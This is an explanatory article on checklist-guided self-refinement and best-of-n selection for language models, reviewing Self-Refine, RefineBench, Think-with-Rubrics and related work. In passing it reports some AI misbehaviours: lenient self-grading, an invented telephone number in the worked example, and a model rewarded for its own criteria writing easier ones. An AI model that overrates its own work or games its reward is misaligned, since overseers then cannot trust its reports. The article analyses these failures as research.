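# Checklist-guided self-refinement and best-of-n selection at inference time

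## How a checklist can revise or select an answer without training

Checklist-guided self-refinement and best-of-n selection are two ways to get a better answer from a language model after its training has ended. Both use a checklist, which is a list of yes/no questions, written for one request, that a good answer should satisfy. In checklist-guided self-refinement, the model drafts an answer, a judge checks it against the questions, and the model rewrites the draft to address the ones it failed. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to the same request, and a program returns the one with the highest checklist score. The model is frozen in both procedures, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change. Both require additional model calls for every request at inference time, when the model is answering a user.

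A checklist is a type of rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Some rubrics score an answer on several dimensions, while a checklist reduces every criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the answer.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reproduces checklist items that a model generated for a request to name the programming language of a short snippet. One item is whether the response identifies the "printf" function as characteristic of C, and another is whether it recognises the conditional statement as typical of C-style languages. A response containing only the word "C" would be correct but would fail both items.

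The judge is the model that checks whether an answer satisfies each checklist item. It can be a separate, stronger model. In self-grading, it is the model that wrote the answer, or a copy of it.

### The two procedures

Refinement runs as a loop:

1. The model reads the request and writes the checklist.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. The judge gives each item a yes or a no for that draft, with a reason.
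4. A program sends the model the request, the draft, and the failed items with the judge's reasons.
5. The model writes a revision.
6. The judge checks the revision, and the loop repeats until every item passes or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

The loop is older than its use with checklists. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft an answer, comment on it in free text and rewrite it, for at most four iterations. They kept every earlier draft and comment in the prompt and returned the last version. Their experiments also suggest that a model revises better when the judge gives reasons. On a task of reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones, and 0 when it had to revise without comments. The gap was much smaller for making code run faster (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8), so the value of a good reason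 seems to depend heavily on the task.

Selection has no loop:

1. The model writes the checklist.
2. The model writes n answers to the request, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
3. The judge gives each item a yes or a no for each answer.
4. A program adds up the passes for each answer, weighting them if some items matter more.
5. The program returns the answer with the highest total.

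Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula for the total. For a request x and an answer o,

$$\text{score}(x,o)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,[z_k=\text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

Here z_k is the judge's verdict on item k and w_k is the item's weight. The square bracket equals 1 when the verdict is True and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, the score is the fraction of items that pass. A negative weight marks an item that describes a fault, so the answer loses points when the judge finds that fault. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer that passes every positively weighted item and has none of the faults scores 1.

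*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights based on the candidate answers rather than in advance. It gives more weight to items that distinguish between the candidates, which keeps trivial or redundant items from diluting the score.

### One request through both

Suppose a building manager wants a notice of at most 40 words. It should tell residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. while engineers replace a pump, how to prepare, and which number to call. The manager forgets to supply the number. The model writes five checklist items and then this draft:

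"Dear residents, the water in our building will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. while engineers replace a pump. We are sorry for the inconvenience."

The table shows the judge's verdicts on the draft, one revision of it, and three further samples. The draft is also the first of the four samples used for selection.

| Checklist item | Draft (sample 1) | Revision | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
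|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give the day and hours? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it give the reason? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Does it tell residents how to prepare? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Does it give a telephone number? | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Is it 40 words or fewer? | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Passes** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **4** | **2** |

In refinement, the 35-word draft fails the preparation and telephone number items. The program returns those two items to the model, which adds the sentence "Please fill a jug and a kettle beforehand for drinking and cooking." This fixes the preparation item but brings the notice to 47 words, so it now fails the length item, which it had passed before. The list of failures sent to the model didn't mention length; the limit appeared only in the original request.

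So the total is still three, and the program needs a rule for which version to keep. Madaan and colleagues had the same problem when their models invented acronyms, because one quality improved from round to round while another declined. They had the model score each quality separately and used those scores to choose the output. A second round would probably improve the notice, since cutting the 12-word apology would bring the text back to 35 words and raise the total to four, but more rounds can't supply the manager's telephone number.

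Samples 2 and 3 tie, with four items passed each. Sample 2 drops the apology and includes the advice about jugs, while sample 3 omits the advice and prints a telephone number that the model made up. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the answer generated first, so the program returns sample 2. If the telephone item counts double, sample 2 scores 4/6 (0.67) and sample 3 scores 5/6 (0.83), so the program returns sample 3 despite its invented number. Adding a sixth item with weight −2, "Does it give a number that the request did not supply?", would lower sample 3 to 3/6, and the program would return sample 2 again.

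Such ties are common. Five equally weighted yes/no items allow only six possible totals, and longer lists reduce ties less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues recorded yes/no scores during training runs in which a model wrote eight answers to each medical or scientific question. Between 26 and 38 percent of pairs of answers to the same question had identical scores. Having the judge rate each item from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings. For their own best-of-n experiments, Zhang and colleagues had the judge read the whole rubric and give each answer one overall score from 0 to 100 instead of scoring items separately.

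### What the procedures cost

Let K be the number of checklist items and m the number of answers the model writes, whether successive versions of one draft or independent samples. If the judge checks one item per call, both procedures need one call for the checklist, m for the answers, and mK for the verdicts, or 1 + m + mK in total. For the notice (K = 5), one round of revision (m = 2) takes 13 calls, while three rounds of revision or a choice among four samples (m = 4) takes 25.

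Best-of-n selection and self-refinement differ more in running time than in the number of model calls. In best-of-n selection, a program can request all the samples at once and then all the verdicts at once, whereas in self-refinement each revision has to wait for the verdicts on the previous version. Refinement prompts also grow if they include every earlier version, as they do in Self-Refine.

Most of the model calls go to judging, and the simplest way to reduce them is to have the judge answer the whole list in a single call. The total falls to 1 + 2m, which is 5 calls for the one-round revision and 9 for the selection. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy, which they measured as agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models. No people checked the labels. Judging the list in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges,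 Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, became more lenient, particularly towards items in the early and middle parts of the list. On science questions, its share of tied pairs rose from 32.5 to 57.0 percent with one answering model and from 26.3 to 63.6 percent with another. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. Single-call judging looks like a reasonable choice with a capable judge and a poor one with a small judge, although people who use small judges are usually the ones trying to save money.

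Stopping sampling early can also save model calls. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes a policy that accepts the first attempt whose score exceeds a threshold and makes at most eight attempts. With the paper's rubric-supervised critic, the policy needed only 1.35 attempts on average. That critic is a trained model, so the figure may not hold for a frozen judge with a checklist. For the notice, with a threshold of four passes, the same policy would stop at sample 2 and use 13 calls instead of 25.

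*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) treats the first sample, returned unchanged, as the baseline that any method using extra model calls must beat. But a method that uses 25 calls should also beat simpler ways of using 25 calls. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed how much this second comparison can matter in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested a scheme in which copies of a model debate one another's answers to school mathematics problems. With nine responses per problem, the debate reached 83.0 percent accuracy, compared with 76.7 percent for a single answer and 88.2 percent for a majority vote over nine independent answers.

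### Where things go wrong

When either procedure returns a bad answer, the fault may lie with the list, the judge or the writer.

The checklist may omit something important. None of the five items about the notice covers whether the telephone number is real, so sample 3 gets a pass for a number that would connect residents to a stranger. Even a flawless judge would miss this, because it answers only the questions on the list. Dividing quality into separate items may even make some omissions harder to catch. Chen, Han and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhang (a single author, separate from the group above) in which judges that gave one overall verdict using a detailed rubric did better than judges that worked item by item on tasks that demand completeness.

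The judge may grade an item incorrectly. For example, a judge that estimates length instead of counting words could easily pass the 47-word revision. A false pass, in which an unmet item is marked as satisfied, prevents repair because only failed items go back to the model. The opposite error makes the model revise something that was already correct. Selection has a further weakness, because the more answers the judge scores, the more likely it is that the top-scoring answer is one it overrated. Self-grading also risks self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate answers from its own model family higher than other judges do.

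Madaan and colleagues found an extreme case of lenient judging in their mathematics test, where ChatGPT commented that everything looked good in its own work in 94 percent of instances. Its solve rate went from 74.8 to 75.0 percent. When an outside source told the models whether the current answer was wrong, they gained five points or more.

Even with a good list and accurate verdicts, the model may be unable to write a better answer. In the case of the missing telephone number, it lacked information, but sometimes it lacks skill. When Madaan and colleagues gave correct feedback to Vicuna-13B, a small model of the time, it often repeated its old output or produced an imaginary conversation instead of a revision. Small models also gained far less than large ones in *RefineBench*, a test of revision by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), even when they were shown the items their answers had failed.

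Selection can succeed only if at least one sample satisfies everything that matters. If each sample does so with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and even a perfect judge cannot exceed that rate. With p at 10 percent and four samples, the limit is about 34 percent. With p at zero, more samples do not help.

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which self-refinement had failed to improve a program or a mathematical solution. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 percent. In only 6 percent did the model fail to apply good feedback correctly. The sample is small and the models are old, but these results bear on how much a checklist can help. A "no" on a specific item narrows down where the error is but gives much less information about how to fix it, and unsuitable fixes were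 the more common problem.

### Steering an answer and measuring it

A checklist score is weak evidence that an answer improved if the same checklist was used to revise or select it. In refinement, the model rewrites its answer with the checklist items in view. Best-of-n selection picks the answer with the highest of n scores, which cannot be lower than the first sample's score even if the judge gives its verdicts at random.

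Experiments therefore need an outside grader that takes no part in revising, selecting or training and measures only the final result. For the notice, the manager could be the grader and would see at once that the number in sample 3 is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues separate the judge, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, from the grader, a larger model called GPT-OSS-120B. The model that writes the answers is not given the rubric. For revision, the judge uses the rubric to pick one to three codes from a fixed list of eight kinds of improvement. A separate call, without the rubric, turns those codes into advice, so the writer cannot simply copy the rubric's wording into its answer. But as is usual in such designs, the judge and the grader work from the same rubric, which comes with the dataset. The grader can expose many of the judge's misreadings, but not omissions from the rubric. The overlap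 is greater in RefineBench, where one checklist supplies both the feedback and the final score.

### Early results on self-refinement

Choosing among samples with a scoring model goes back at least to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier to pick solutions to mathematics problems. A year later, Bai and colleagues had a model improve its responses by following a written set of rules, a "constitution". *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) gives both as antecedents of current methods. Self-Refine (2023) had models revise their output using their own feedback. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, this improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, mostly in the early iterations, though mathematics gained almost nothing. Human readers preferred the refined output even to all four of ChatGPT's independent samples, although four samples took four calls and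 four full iterations took nine. According to the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, a 2024 method named TICK then added yes/no checklists to the refinement loop.

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues responded to this optimism by pointing out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which protects right answers from being changed. With the correct answers, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without them, its accuracy fell to 75.1 percent after one round of revision and 74.7 after two. Over two rounds, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent and Llama-2 from 62.0 to 36.5. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one.

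Their other objection concerns a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The feedback prompt clearly said that the text must use all of them, but the first prompt did not. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8 percent of the words in its first draft, with one call. The original procedure had covered 67.0 percent with seven calls, and applying its revision step to the better first drafts lowered coverage to 75.1 percent. A fair test of checklist-guided refinement should therefore include a run in which the model sees the checklist before it writes its first draft. Otherwise, any gain may come from the extra instructions rather than the revision.

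Both papers tested models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so their scores are weak evidence of what 2026 models can do. Huang and colleagues also limited their negative finding to reasoning. They allowed that a model might judge the style or safety of its own answers well enough to improve them, and many checklist items are closer to those judgments than to checking a proof. On reasoning, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models are still weak at verifying their own answers, and that training a model to solve a task better does not bring a matching improvement in checking its solutions to that task.

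## A model that revises its answers with its own checklist verdicts

In *Check Your Work*, Cook and colleagues use the same kind of checklist to train a model and to revise its answers at inference time, so the paper is a natural place to look for a comparison of the two uses. They argue that feedback from a model works best as small questions written for the particular request. The common alternative, a single score for the whole answer, doesn't show what was wrong with it.

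In training, a program combines the verdicts into one number, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In refinement, the verdicts stay in words, and Cook and colleagues call the checklist a "policy improvement operator". The policy is the model's way of answering, and the operator is a procedure that starts from it and produces better answers. Training is done once and the improvement stays in the weights, whereas refinement requires extra model calls for every request.

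A poor checklist undermines both self-refinement and best-of-n selection, and the refinement loop doesn't fix the checklist. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* therefore applies the loop to the checklist itself. A model rates its checklist, comments on it and generates a new one. The 2024 method that the paper builds on revised only the answers.

### Weighting items by how well they separate the answers

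Cook and colleagues turn verdicts into a reward with a scheme they call DIVA (discriminative variance weighting), which gives more weight to items that distinguish between the candidate answers. The simplest rule of this kind, used here only as an illustration, weights each item by the variance of its verdicts. If a share p of the answers passes an item, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero when all the answers pass or all fail and peaks at 0.25 when half pass.

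Suppose a user asks for a quick vegetarian recipe for two, and the model writes four answers. The "difficulty" column uses a different rule, explained below the table.

| Checklist item | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Variance weight | Difficulty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dish vegetarian? | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| Are the quantities for two people? | yes | yes | no | no | 0.25 | 0.60 |
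| Does it take 30 minutes or less? | no | no | yes | no | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **1** | | |
| **Total, variance weights** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.19** | **0** | | |
| **Total, difficulty weights** | **0.70** | **0.70** | **0.95** | **0.10** | | |

The vegetarian item adds one point to every equally weighted total. Without it the totals would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, with the same order and gaps, so the item doesn't affect which answer best-of-n selection returns. When the score is the fraction of items passed, the item shrinks answer 1's lead over answer 4 from a half to a third. That may matter in training, where the size of a gap can affect the update. Variance weighting can therefore help selection only through how it weights the items on which the answers differ. Here it breaks the three-way tie in favour of answers 1 and 2, because the item about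 quantities splits the pool evenly.

This may not be the right way to break the tie. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on infrastructure, weights each check by (1 − p) + 0.1, where p is the share of recorded attempts that passed it. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest one scores about 0.53 under these weights instead of 0.875. For the recipes, the same rule picks answer 3, the only one that met the time limit. Variance weighting and difficulty weighting differ most on rare passes. If one answer in 20 passes an item, its variance weight is about a fifth of the maximum, while its difficulty weight is close to the maximum. Variance weighting therefore gives little credit for a rare pass even when the answer earned it, but difficulty weighting gives a lot of credit even when the judge passed the answer by mistake.

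Judging errors also create variance. If every answer satisfies an item but the judge wrongly fails one in ten, the variance is about 0.09, and all of it is noise. If the judge's verdicts are random, about half the answers pass and the item gets nearly the highest possible weight. Variance weighting could therefore favour the items that the judge scores least reliably.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) raises a related objection to variance filtering, a cruder method that drops items with no variance and keeps the rest. Filtering cannot rank the items it keeps, and it cannot tell whether the stronger systems are the ones passing them. Variance weighting gives a ranking, but it shares the second weakness. *CalibratedRubric* turns to a model from educational testing in which the chance that system i passes item j is

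$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. *CalibratedRubric* removes items with a negative *a*, which better systems pass less often. However, estimating these quantities requires much more data than three items and four answers.

A developer can also try to deal with easy items before any answers exist. The prompt in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has the rubric writer consider which criteria all reasonably good answers will soon pass, and cut them, lower their weight, or keep them only where necessary. This takes less compute than sampling a pool of answers, but it relies on the writer's guess about what those answers will look like.

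This weighting does not carry over naturally to refinement, which starts from a single draft. Worse, an item that every answer fails has zero variance, even though it may be the most useful one for revising a draft. DIVA's success in training is therefore weak evidence that checklist feedback helps a model revise.

### The training gain and the revision gain

For training, Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% win-rate improvement on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. AlpacaEval 2.0 has a language model compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Their method beat earlier checklist methods and reward models that give one overall score. The 11.8% could mean percentage points or a relative gain. From a starting win rate of 40%, a gain of 11.8 percentage points would give 51.8%, while a relative gain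 of 11.8% would give 44.7%.

For refinement, they report that checklist feedback outperforms free-form sequential self-correction, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer without a checklist. The abstract gives no figure for the difference.

The two headline results can't be compared directly, because one is an improvement in win rate after training and the other is an advantage over a rival revision method. A revision method can beat its rival and still return something worse than the first draft. A fair comparison would use the same starting model, requests and outside grader to score the untrained model's first answers, its revised answers and the trained model's first answers. Scoring the trained model's revised answers as well would show whether revision still helps after training. If it adds little, training has probably taught the model to get right in its first draft what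 it previously had to fix.

### What a fair test against free-form criticism would control

Free-form criticism can be specific. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) prompts its critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong. The critic must check whether the reasoning leads to the conclusion and whether the answer addresses the exact question, including any units. It may report only errors it can identify specifically, and if the answer is sound, it writes "No errors found."

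Those instructions are the same for every question, so a critic of the water notice would have to notice unprompted that residents need a telephone number. The checklist has an item for it. The checklist also makes it harder to approve an answer carelessly. ChatGPT needed only one lenient comment to approve its own mathematics, but a judge with a five-item list would have to approve each item separately. That seems a plausible reason for the advantage that Cook and colleagues report, although a lenient judge could still approve all five items.

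Free-form self-correction may also be a weak baseline. In 2024 the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no successful self-correction with feedback from prompted models, except on tasks exceptionally well suited to it. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. Newer models may do better, but a checklist method that beats free-form criticism might only be making answers worse by a smaller amount.

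The number of calls also needs to match. One round of free-form correction takes three calls, and three rounds take seven. One round with a five-item checklist, not counting any grading of the revision, takes eight calls if the judge checks one item per call and four if it checks the whole list at once.

Revising against a checklist can also make answers longer. Many items check whether something is present, and the easiest way to turn a "no" into a "yes" is to add a sentence, as the model did with the water notice. Judges that compare whole answers tend to favour longer ones, which is why AlpacaEval 2.0 also has a length-controlled win rate. A better checklist removes part of the problem. The prompt in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) forbids criteria that demand extra length, detail or formatting when the task leaves these open, and requires that a concise answer be able to pass every criterion.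 But a model can still pad its answer while fixing a reasonable item, so an experiment should report word counts for both methods or compare answers of similar length.

The checklist itself is the hardest thing to control for because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out, extra instructions can improve answers on their own. To separate this effect from that of the verdicts, an experimenter could have the model revise one group of drafts using the checklist without verdicts, and another using the checklist with verdicts on a different answer. If both groups improve as much as drafts revised with their own verdicts, the gain comes from a second look at the requirements, not from the verdicts. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* argues that many studies of self-correction run the wrong experiments because they don't define their research question clearly. A checklist study could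 easily make this mistake by testing whether checklists help instead of whether a model's own verdicts help.

### Writing the criteria before the answer

If restating the requirements does most of the work, the model could write the criteria before its first draft and skip the judging altogether. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, train a model to do this. Given a request x, the model writes a rubric r and then an answer y in the same output. The probability of the whole output is

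$$\pi(r,y\mid x)=\pi(r\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,r)$$

In the second factor, the answer depends on the rubric as well as the request. Chen and colleagues call criteria used this way "prior constraints", in contrast to TICK's feedback on a finished draft. They also describe Co-ReAct, an intermediate approach for agents, which writes criteria for each next action based on the steps taken so far.

Writing the criteria first saves many calls, and no revision can break a requirement that the draft already met. But the model cannot predict which mistakes it will make. It may write "40 words or fewer" at the top of its output and still produce 47 words, and no judge checks the count.

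Yu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which failed to follow the required format in about 20 percent of samples. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 requests with rubrics and answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 27,000 requests. A separate verifier checked each answer against two rubrics, one from the dataset and one that the model had written itself. The verifier, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, reached 93.2 percent accuracy on 1,500 response pairs, compared with 86.3 percent for Qwen3-8B before this training.

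The reward weighted the dataset's rubric at 0.3, the model's own rubric at 0.5 and format at 0.2. Rewarding a model for meeting its own criteria encourages it to write very easy ones. To discourage this, the format reward was highest for ten criteria and fell to zero at five or 15. That rules out a list of two trivial criteria, but a list of ten would still earn the full format reward.

The table gives average scores on three tests of instruction following: IFEval, IFBench and InfoBench.

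| What the model does first | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 51.20 | 53.94 |
| Thinks freely, then answers | 51.97 | 54.01 |
| Writes criteria, then answers | 53.22 | 57.88 |

The criteria-first model's final lead over free thinking is 3.87 points, but part of it comes from the reward, since only the criteria-first model was rewarded for meeting its own rubric. Without that part of the reward, it scored 56.81 and still led by 2.80. The lead also varied across tests. On IFBench, the free-thinking model scored 24.83 after fine-tuning, the same as the criteria-first model's final score, but reinforcement learning then lowered its score to 22.11.

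All of these models were fine-tuned, so the results don't show what a frozen model would gain from writing criteria first. The closest evidence is the 1.25-point lead before reinforcement learning, but that model had already been trained on Gemini's examples.

Yu and colleagues also tried dropping the dataset's rubric and rewarding the model only for satisfying its own criteria. The model still became better at following instructions, with an average score of 57.17, slightly above the 56.81 it reached with the dataset's rubric alone. But the criteria it wrote got worse. When Qwen3-8B used them to judge answers in RewardBench-2, a test for judges, its accuracy was 68.13 percent, compared with 71.26 percent using rubrics from the untrained base model and 74.55 percent using rubrics from the model trained on the dataset's rubric alone.

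## What RefineBench shows about revising with and without the checklist

A checklist might help a model revise because the verdicts show what went wrong, or because the list restates what a good answer needs. RefineBench comes close to separating these explanations. Lee and colleagues had models revise their answers with no feedback, with the whole checklist but no verdicts, or with only the items the answer had failed.

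### How the benchmark works

RefineBench contains 1,000 problems in 11 domains. Mathematics makes up 32 percent of them, humanities and social science 19 percent, and law 14 percent. The problems come from essay tests at South Korean universities, the California Bar Exam, a Stanford collection of mathematics and statistics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Some have a single exact answer, while others require an essay or a proof.

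Each problem has its own checklist, with 9.9 items on average and at most 23. Some lists came from the institutions that set the exams. For most problems, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted a list from the question and a reference answer, and Lee and colleagues reviewed and corrected it. They then dropped the 1.1 percent of items that GPT-4.1 judged the reference answer to fail. On a sample of 100 problems, experts with doctorates considered 821 of 854 items (96.1 percent) appropriate.

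Each of the 34 models had up to five turns, one for a first answer and four for revisions. After each turn, GPT-4.1 judged the answer against the whole checklist in one call, without giving reasons. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 90 percent of the time, the highest agreement among six candidate judges.

The main score, Pass, counts an answer only if it satisfies every checklist item. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers satisfied 72.5 percent of their items on average, and 29.5 percent of the answers satisfied all of them. If items failed independently, only about 4 percent of ten-item answers would be complete, so the failures must cluster in particular problems. Pass also gives an answer that narrowly fails the same zero as a blank one, so a small fix can raise the score a lot. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the average share of items passed, and the two scores sometimes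 move in opposite directions.

### Results in the three conditions

The first condition is unguided self-refinement. The prompt instructs the model to stop if there is absolutely nothing left to refine and otherwise to continue, with no hint that anything is wrong. In the second condition, the prompt also includes the full checklist, and the model must identify which items its answer fails. In the third, which Lee and colleagues call guided refinement, a program turns each failed item into an instruction ("The response should accurately...") and sends the model only those instructions. Lee and colleagues ran the second condition on two models.

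The table gives Pass for the first answer and after the fourth revision.

| Model | First answer | No feedback | Whole checklist | Failed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

When revising without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points. When shown the checklist items they had failed, most of the larger models improved much more, and several came close to a perfect score. The small LLaMA model also improved, but more than two-thirds of its answers were still incomplete after four revisions.

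GPT-5 ended well behind older and smaller models such as o3-mini (98.2), possibly because of the limit on output length rather than weakness at using feedback. After four guided revisions, GPT-5 passed 81.1 percent of all items, and 79.0 percent of its answers were complete. Its incomplete answers must therefore have passed only about 10 percent of their items, compared with roughly 70 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Answers that fail nearly every item are probably cut off or empty. Lee and colleagues limited output to 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and a model that reasons at length can use up that limit before it writes its answer. They list the token limit among the settings that might change their results.

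Unguided revision also looks worse when measured by the share of checklist items passed than by Pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Pass score rose from 29.5 to 31.3, but its share of items passed fell from 72.5 to 71.4 percent. Of the 21 reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, 12 increased their share, eight lost ground and one stayed level. The share fell for all 13 of the other models, including LLaMA-4-Maverick, which lost almost ten points.

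Some models improved much more in particular fields than these averages suggest. Without any feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, although both barely improved in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 did the reverse, improving more in mathematics and statistics than in law. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench but improved clearly on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition where it already solved many problems at the first attempt. So the results don't support a general claim that models can't improve their own work.

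### Overlooking a fault or not knowing the criterion

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can repair their answers but struggle to identify what needs repair. A model can fail at this in two different ways. It may know that an essay should discuss a certain passage but not notice that its draft omits it, or it may not know that the examiner wanted the passage discussed.

The whole-checklist condition gives the model the criteria and leaves the checking to it. Lee and colleagues describe this condition as showing which elements require revision, but the prompt doesn't mark the failed items. Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 75.8, which is 44.5 points above its score with no feedback. Showing it the failed items raised its score by 63.4 points, so the whole checklist achieved about 70 percent of that gain. For LLaMA-3.1-70B the figure is 67 percent, so both models got most of the gain from guided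 refinement without being told which items they had failed.

The scores after each revision show when verdicts begin to matter.

| Model and prompt | 1st revision | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole checklist | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed items | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, whole checklist | 45.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, failed items | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |

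At the first revision, LLaMA-3.1-70B did slightly better with the whole checklist than with only the items its draft had failed, possibly because the whole list also reminded it not to break requirements it had already met. After the first revision, the whole-checklist runs almost stopped improving, while the runs that received fresh verdicts kept improving. It seems that a model can use a checklist to make one good revision, but is much worse at finding what that revision missed.

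These models failed to find what to repair mainly because they lacked the criteria. They also overlooked faults after seeing the criteria, but this accounts for the smaller part of the gap. The conclusion that models can't find what to repair is therefore too broad.

Even that division may overstate how much checking the models do, because some checklist items contain part of the solution. In one ecology problem about mimicry, the model must pick the three correct groupings of species from a list of eight. One checklist item is whether the response lists only the correct groupings, "(i.e., 1, 4, and 8)", so the model can copy the answer without understanding mimicry. In a programming problem, the items reveal that the program should examine only the second character of each statement and use the faster of two methods to recognise it, which is most of the solution. Other lists reveal much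 less. For a problem about six statements in probability theory, one item is whether the response correctly labels each statement true or false, but nothing in the list gives the labels.

The checklists include such details because the prompt for writing them tells the model to break down the key points that made the reference answer good. A model that writes a checklist for a new request has no reference answer. It could write an item about finding the correct groupings, but it could name those groupings only if it had already solved the problem. The 75.8 and 94.7 in RefineBench are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a model using its own checklist, however good model-written checklists are in general.

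In RefineBench, as in the Self-Refine task that Huang and colleagues criticised, the model sees the full requirements only after its first answer. A model given the checklist from the start might well reach Gemini's 70.7 in a single call. Until someone tests this, the results show that the information in the checklist helps, but the value of revising remains uncertain.

Lee and colleagues suggest using checklist-based rewards to train models to find the items that need work. This could teach a model what examiners generally look for, such as an explicit counterexample for each false statement. It seems less likely to help with items that contain facts specific to one problem, because the model would still need to know those facts.

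### When the same list guides and grades

In guided refinement, the same checklist items guide the revision and determine the score. The score gain therefore reflects both a better response and compliance with criteria the model was shown.

To imitate users who give incomplete feedback, Lee and colleagues split each checklist in half, gave the models only one half as feedback, and scored the revised answers on both. The models accurately addressed the disclosed items but continued to struggle with the undisclosed ones. If the feedback had prompted a more careful revision of the whole answer, the undisclosed half should have improved too. A score in the nineties after guided refinement is therefore weak evidence of any quality the checklist omits.

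The checklists do omit things. One engineering problem asks for the signals that two antennas transmit in two time slots. Its six checklist items cover the intermediate steps, but none covers whether the final signals are right, so an answer could pass all six with a wrong result. The reference answer gives final signals for the second slot that contradict its working. This example may be unrepresentative, since engineering had the lowest expert approval, 89.1 percent, of the domains for which Lee and colleagues break down the ratings.

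GPT-4.1 judged the final results, but it also helped draft the checklists, filtered the items and supplied the verdicts for guided refinement. A revision loop that uses these verdicts tends to collect false passes, because each revision gives GPT-4.1 another chance to pass an unmet item by mistake. If it wrongly passed an unmet item one time in ten, independently at each revision, the chance of at least one false pass in four revisions would be about 34 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower, since 90 percent agreement with people doesn't show how the errors divide between false passes and false failures. Still, a judge with 90 percent agreement isn't reliable enough to support a score as precise as 98.4.

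Grading is strictly independent of the revision only in the no-feedback condition, where neither the checklist nor the judge influences how the model revises. That condition also shows almost no gain. A stronger design for the other conditions would reserve some checklist items for grading, as the half-list test does, and have a different judge or a person apply them.

Guided refinement is still useful because it imitates a user who knows exactly what is missing, though it is a poor imitation of a model working alone. If a lawyer tells a model that a memo must cover two more remedies, covering them is the improvement the lawyer wanted. Lee and colleagues examined 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 10 percent asked for some kind of revision.

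### When a revision breaks even

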